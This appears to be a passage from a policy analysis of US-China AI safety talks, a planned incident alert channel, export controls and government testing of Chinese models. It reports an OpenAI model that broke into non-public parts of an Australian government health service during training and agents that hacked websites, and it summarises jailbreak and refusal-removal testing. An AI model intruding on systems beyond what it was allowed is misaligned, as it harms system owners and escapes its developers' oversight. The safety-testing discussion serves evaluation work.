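According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Chinese state media reported that Xi had called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "permanently" under human control. His reported remarks were a proposal about AI in general, not an account of a military agreement. Bessent may have described something the leaders said in private, or he may have presented a general sentiment they shared as a commitment. Beijing is not known to have contradicted him.

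### What the incident channel still lacks

On 16 November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the alert mechanism was not yet operational. People briefed on the preparations had told Reuters that the governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This can work when the officials know each other, but it is slow at night, and a change of minister could interrupt it.

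The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents either side would have to report, or what the recipient of an alert should do (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that an incident might mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

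A case from Australia shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese engineers would have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines and might have taken it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by EconoTimes and AFP, argues that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

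The US government could send an alert only if it knew about the intrusion. OpenAI would have to notice what its model had done and tell officials, who would then decide whether it was serious enough to report to Beijing. Anthropic's June promise to report major jailbreaks and misuse does not clearly cover a model that breaks into a system on its own. Chinese developers would need a similar duty to report to their own government for the channel to work in the other direction.

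Officials may also hesitate to send a warning because it could reveal how they learned of the incident, or that a laboratory lost control of a model. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short alert form that gives the time, the systems affected and whether the activity has stopped, but omits the model's design and the intelligence source. No public statement mentions such a form.

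It is also unclear whether the working teams have met since September. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that they would hold the next dialogue on 27 November, under the trade consultation mechanism, and had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. As of early December, no account of a session on that date is publicly known. Bloomberg described the Shenzhen talks as the first AI dialogue, but MOFCOM counts the September meeting as the first.

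Agricultural talks moved faster. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chips, and that early results could build trust. Both countries also have long experience measuring soybean trade.

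### Trade disputes in the safety talks

Greer excluded chips from the AI talks in September, but trade disputes did not stay out for long. When MOFCOM protested against the order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems, it asked Washington to make full use of the AI dialogue, in effect inviting it to discuss a purchasing ban in a forum meant for shared risks. This suggests that Beijing saw the dispute as a reason to use the channel rather than leave it.

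China's response to the November rule on rented chips was harsher. The commerce ministry said the rule deviated from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

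Neither ministry identified the understanding that Washington had broken. It was probably not the agreement on AI incidents, which has nothing to do with chips. *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV Profit, described a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Each side had reason to think the other was cheating, as American officials had complained that shipments of rare-earth magnets were too small and too slow.

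Some of the same officials handle both the AI dialogue and the restrictions, and the two overlap in time. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and he pushed through the chip rule, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's MOFCOM both speaks for the trade consultations that include the dialogue and drafted the export controls on Chinese models.

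Bessent and He Lifeng, who now handle both trade and AI safety, have the authority to make a deal, while the science officials and diplomats in the 2024 talks could not offer trade concessions. But either side can now make a safety agreement depend on tariffs or minerals. When Bessent asks how a Chinese developer tests its models, his counterparts may also suspect that he wants to know how close it is to American performance.

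### What the order of events can show

The June order against Anthropic did not prevent Trump and Xi from agreeing on the incident channel three months later. By then, Homeland Security had also signed the DeepSeek order, though it was not yet public. Beijing may have known about it, since officials had to notify DeepSeek first.

The chip rule also cannot explain why the channel was not working by mid-November, because BIS announced the rule on November 16, the same day VOA relayed Reuters' report that the channel was not yet operational. Seven weeks is not long for two governments to arrange staff and procedures, and they might have taken as long without any dispute.

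The rule also did not lead Xi to cancel the Shenzhen meeting three days later. But the leaders had planned their visits long before, and the harm may come later, if a working group stops answering messages. Bessent insists that the competition will not affect the agreement on military AI, but he helped create the rule and could be expected to say this.

The same concerns about AI may have encouraged both the controls and the talks, even if neither influenced the other. Models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and AFP notes that OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked into websites drew attention to out-of-control agents. A government worried by this might restrict models and seek a hotline in the same month.

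The United States had restricted chip sales to China for more than a year before the Geneva meeting in 2024, so safety talks can take place alongside export controls. It is not known whether the talks would have gone further without the controls, because none have been held without them.

### Safety testing during the June order

Bessent's hope of exchanging testing practices depends on testers having access to the models. On paper, the June order against Anthropic cut off some testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped look for ways around Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model came out. Because the institute is a foreign government body and Lutnick's letter made no exception for allies, it would have needed a licence to continue. His later exemption for trusted partners covered only organisations in the United States.

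Neither the institute nor Anthropic is known to have said whether the order interrupted any tests. Any interruption lasted at most eighteen days, and the institute could still have tested Anthropic's older models and other developers' models. But the timing was unfortunate, because Anthropic was then building a new classifier and could have used help from people who had already tried to break its safeguards.

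Anthropic has also not said how many of the foreign employees who lost access worked on safety, or what work they could not do without it. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, checked the changed safeguards, so at least one team of testers kept working.

A longer order of the same kind would harm safety work more than these eighteen days suggest. To learn what a model could do if misused, testers need a version with few safeguards, which is the one officials have most reason to restrict. The Commerce Secretary could solve much of this problem with a one-paragraph licence exception for government testing institutes in allied countries.

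### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI did not need an agreement with Beijing to test Chinese models. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 using weights the developers had published, so neither company had to consent or know about the tests. If it had relied on Chinese developers' own claims, the US government would have found it much harder to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

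Weights give a tester several things that hosted access does not:

- The developer cannot see the test questions, some of which concern weapons or attacks on real software.
- The model cannot change between two tests, because the file stays the same.
- Testers can train away the model's refusals to find out what it could do for someone who had done the same.
- They can examine the model's internal calculations for signs of hidden behaviour.

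CAISI's September 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models produced a result that safety negotiators could discuss. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese researchers have some reason to distrust this result because CAISI is in the same department as BIS, but anyone can download the same weights and run similar tests to check it.

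Chinese researchers cannot inspect the leading American models directly, because the weights are secret. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, included closed American models in a risk assessment it published in July 2025, but testers who use a model over the internet can measure only its answers. Another order like Lutnick's would require a licence even for this kind of testing.

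American officials therefore know more about Chinese models than Chinese officials know about American ones. This helps Washington compete but weakens a safety dialogue, since China would be discussing its models' flaws in public while American companies disclosed theirs selectively.

### Testing under the Chinese draft

China's proposed controls would not affect most of CAISI's current work, because they exempt weights that are already public. If MOFCOM keeps its promise to license open releases automatically, CAISI could download a successor to GLM-5.2 as it did the original.

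The effect would be greater if developers published less. CAISI can test Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, only as a customer, so Alibaba could see the questions, close the account or change the model between tests. The draft's exemption for hosted access would still let American testers use such models, but the evidence would be weaker.

The draft is strictest about dangerous abilities, where shared testing would be most useful. CAISI could further train the published Kimi K3.1 Pro to try to restore the cyber ability that Moonshot held back, but asking Moonshot for the stronger version would raise a question of export law.

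Export controls would also complicate safety testing of unreleased models. If Beijing and Washington agreed to test each other's models before release, a Chinese developer that sent its weights to a laboratory in Maryland would be exporting them. For a large model it would need the ordinary licence, which requires a signed contract, even though nobody would be paying for the test. MOFCOM could solve this by adding government safety testing to its list of automatic licences, which already includes joint research using foreign resources.

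### Whether controls help or hurt cooperation

Supporters can argue that the controls limit misuse, whatever their effect on diplomacy. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. Bessent calls Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and says that keeping the American lead is the best defence against them. If the chip rule delays the next large open-weight model by six months, defenders have six more months to fix their software.

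This is a fair argument for controlling chips, but a much weaker one for the June order if a Chinese model also had the disputed ability, as Anthropic's tests suggested. Delay also hurts defenders, such as the foreign organisations that lost access to Mythos 5.

The second argument is that controls give Washington something to trade, because Beijing wants access to chips more than almost anything else on the technology agenda. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than any other current issue, except perhaps Taiwan. In principle, American negotiators could relax some controls in return for inspections of Chinese laboratories or limits on publishing the most dangerous models.

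Washington has not publicly traded its export controls for Chinese concessions on AI safety. Greer kept chips out of the September talks, and BIS tightened the controls three days before Shenzhen without asking for a safety concession. Chinese developers weakened their models' cyber skills after Beijing's own draft, which is the clearest recent change in how they handle a dangerous ability. American pressure may have contributed to that draft, but there is no evidence that Washington traded anything for it.

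Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If controls help preserve that lead, they may make cooperation easier to justify in Washington even as they make it less attractive to Beijing. Chan still considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and warns that distrust between the governments could hinder even modest exchanges.

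The case against controls rests on the distrust between the two governments and the loss of shared evidence. Chinese officials who believe Washington wants to hold back their industry have little reason to tell Bessent when one of their models fails, because he might use the information to justify another restriction. American officials who suspect Chinese developers of copying American models have a similar reason to keep test results to themselves.

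The Cold War suggests that countries that distrust each other can still cooperate in some ways. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, while the United States and its allies kept a strict embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. The hotline did not require either side to reveal its weapons. A channel for reporting AI incidents could work similarly, because a government can report that an AI agent has escaped without handing over the agent. Joint testing would require sharing far more, and both countries' controls now restrict the models and know-how it would need.

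Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. GLM-5.2 would be a convenient model to test, since both governments already have the weights and can run it without the other's permission. CAISI and a Chinese institute could ask it the same questions and compare the results. Only the questions and scores would have to cross the border, although some questions about cyberattacks might need an export licence.
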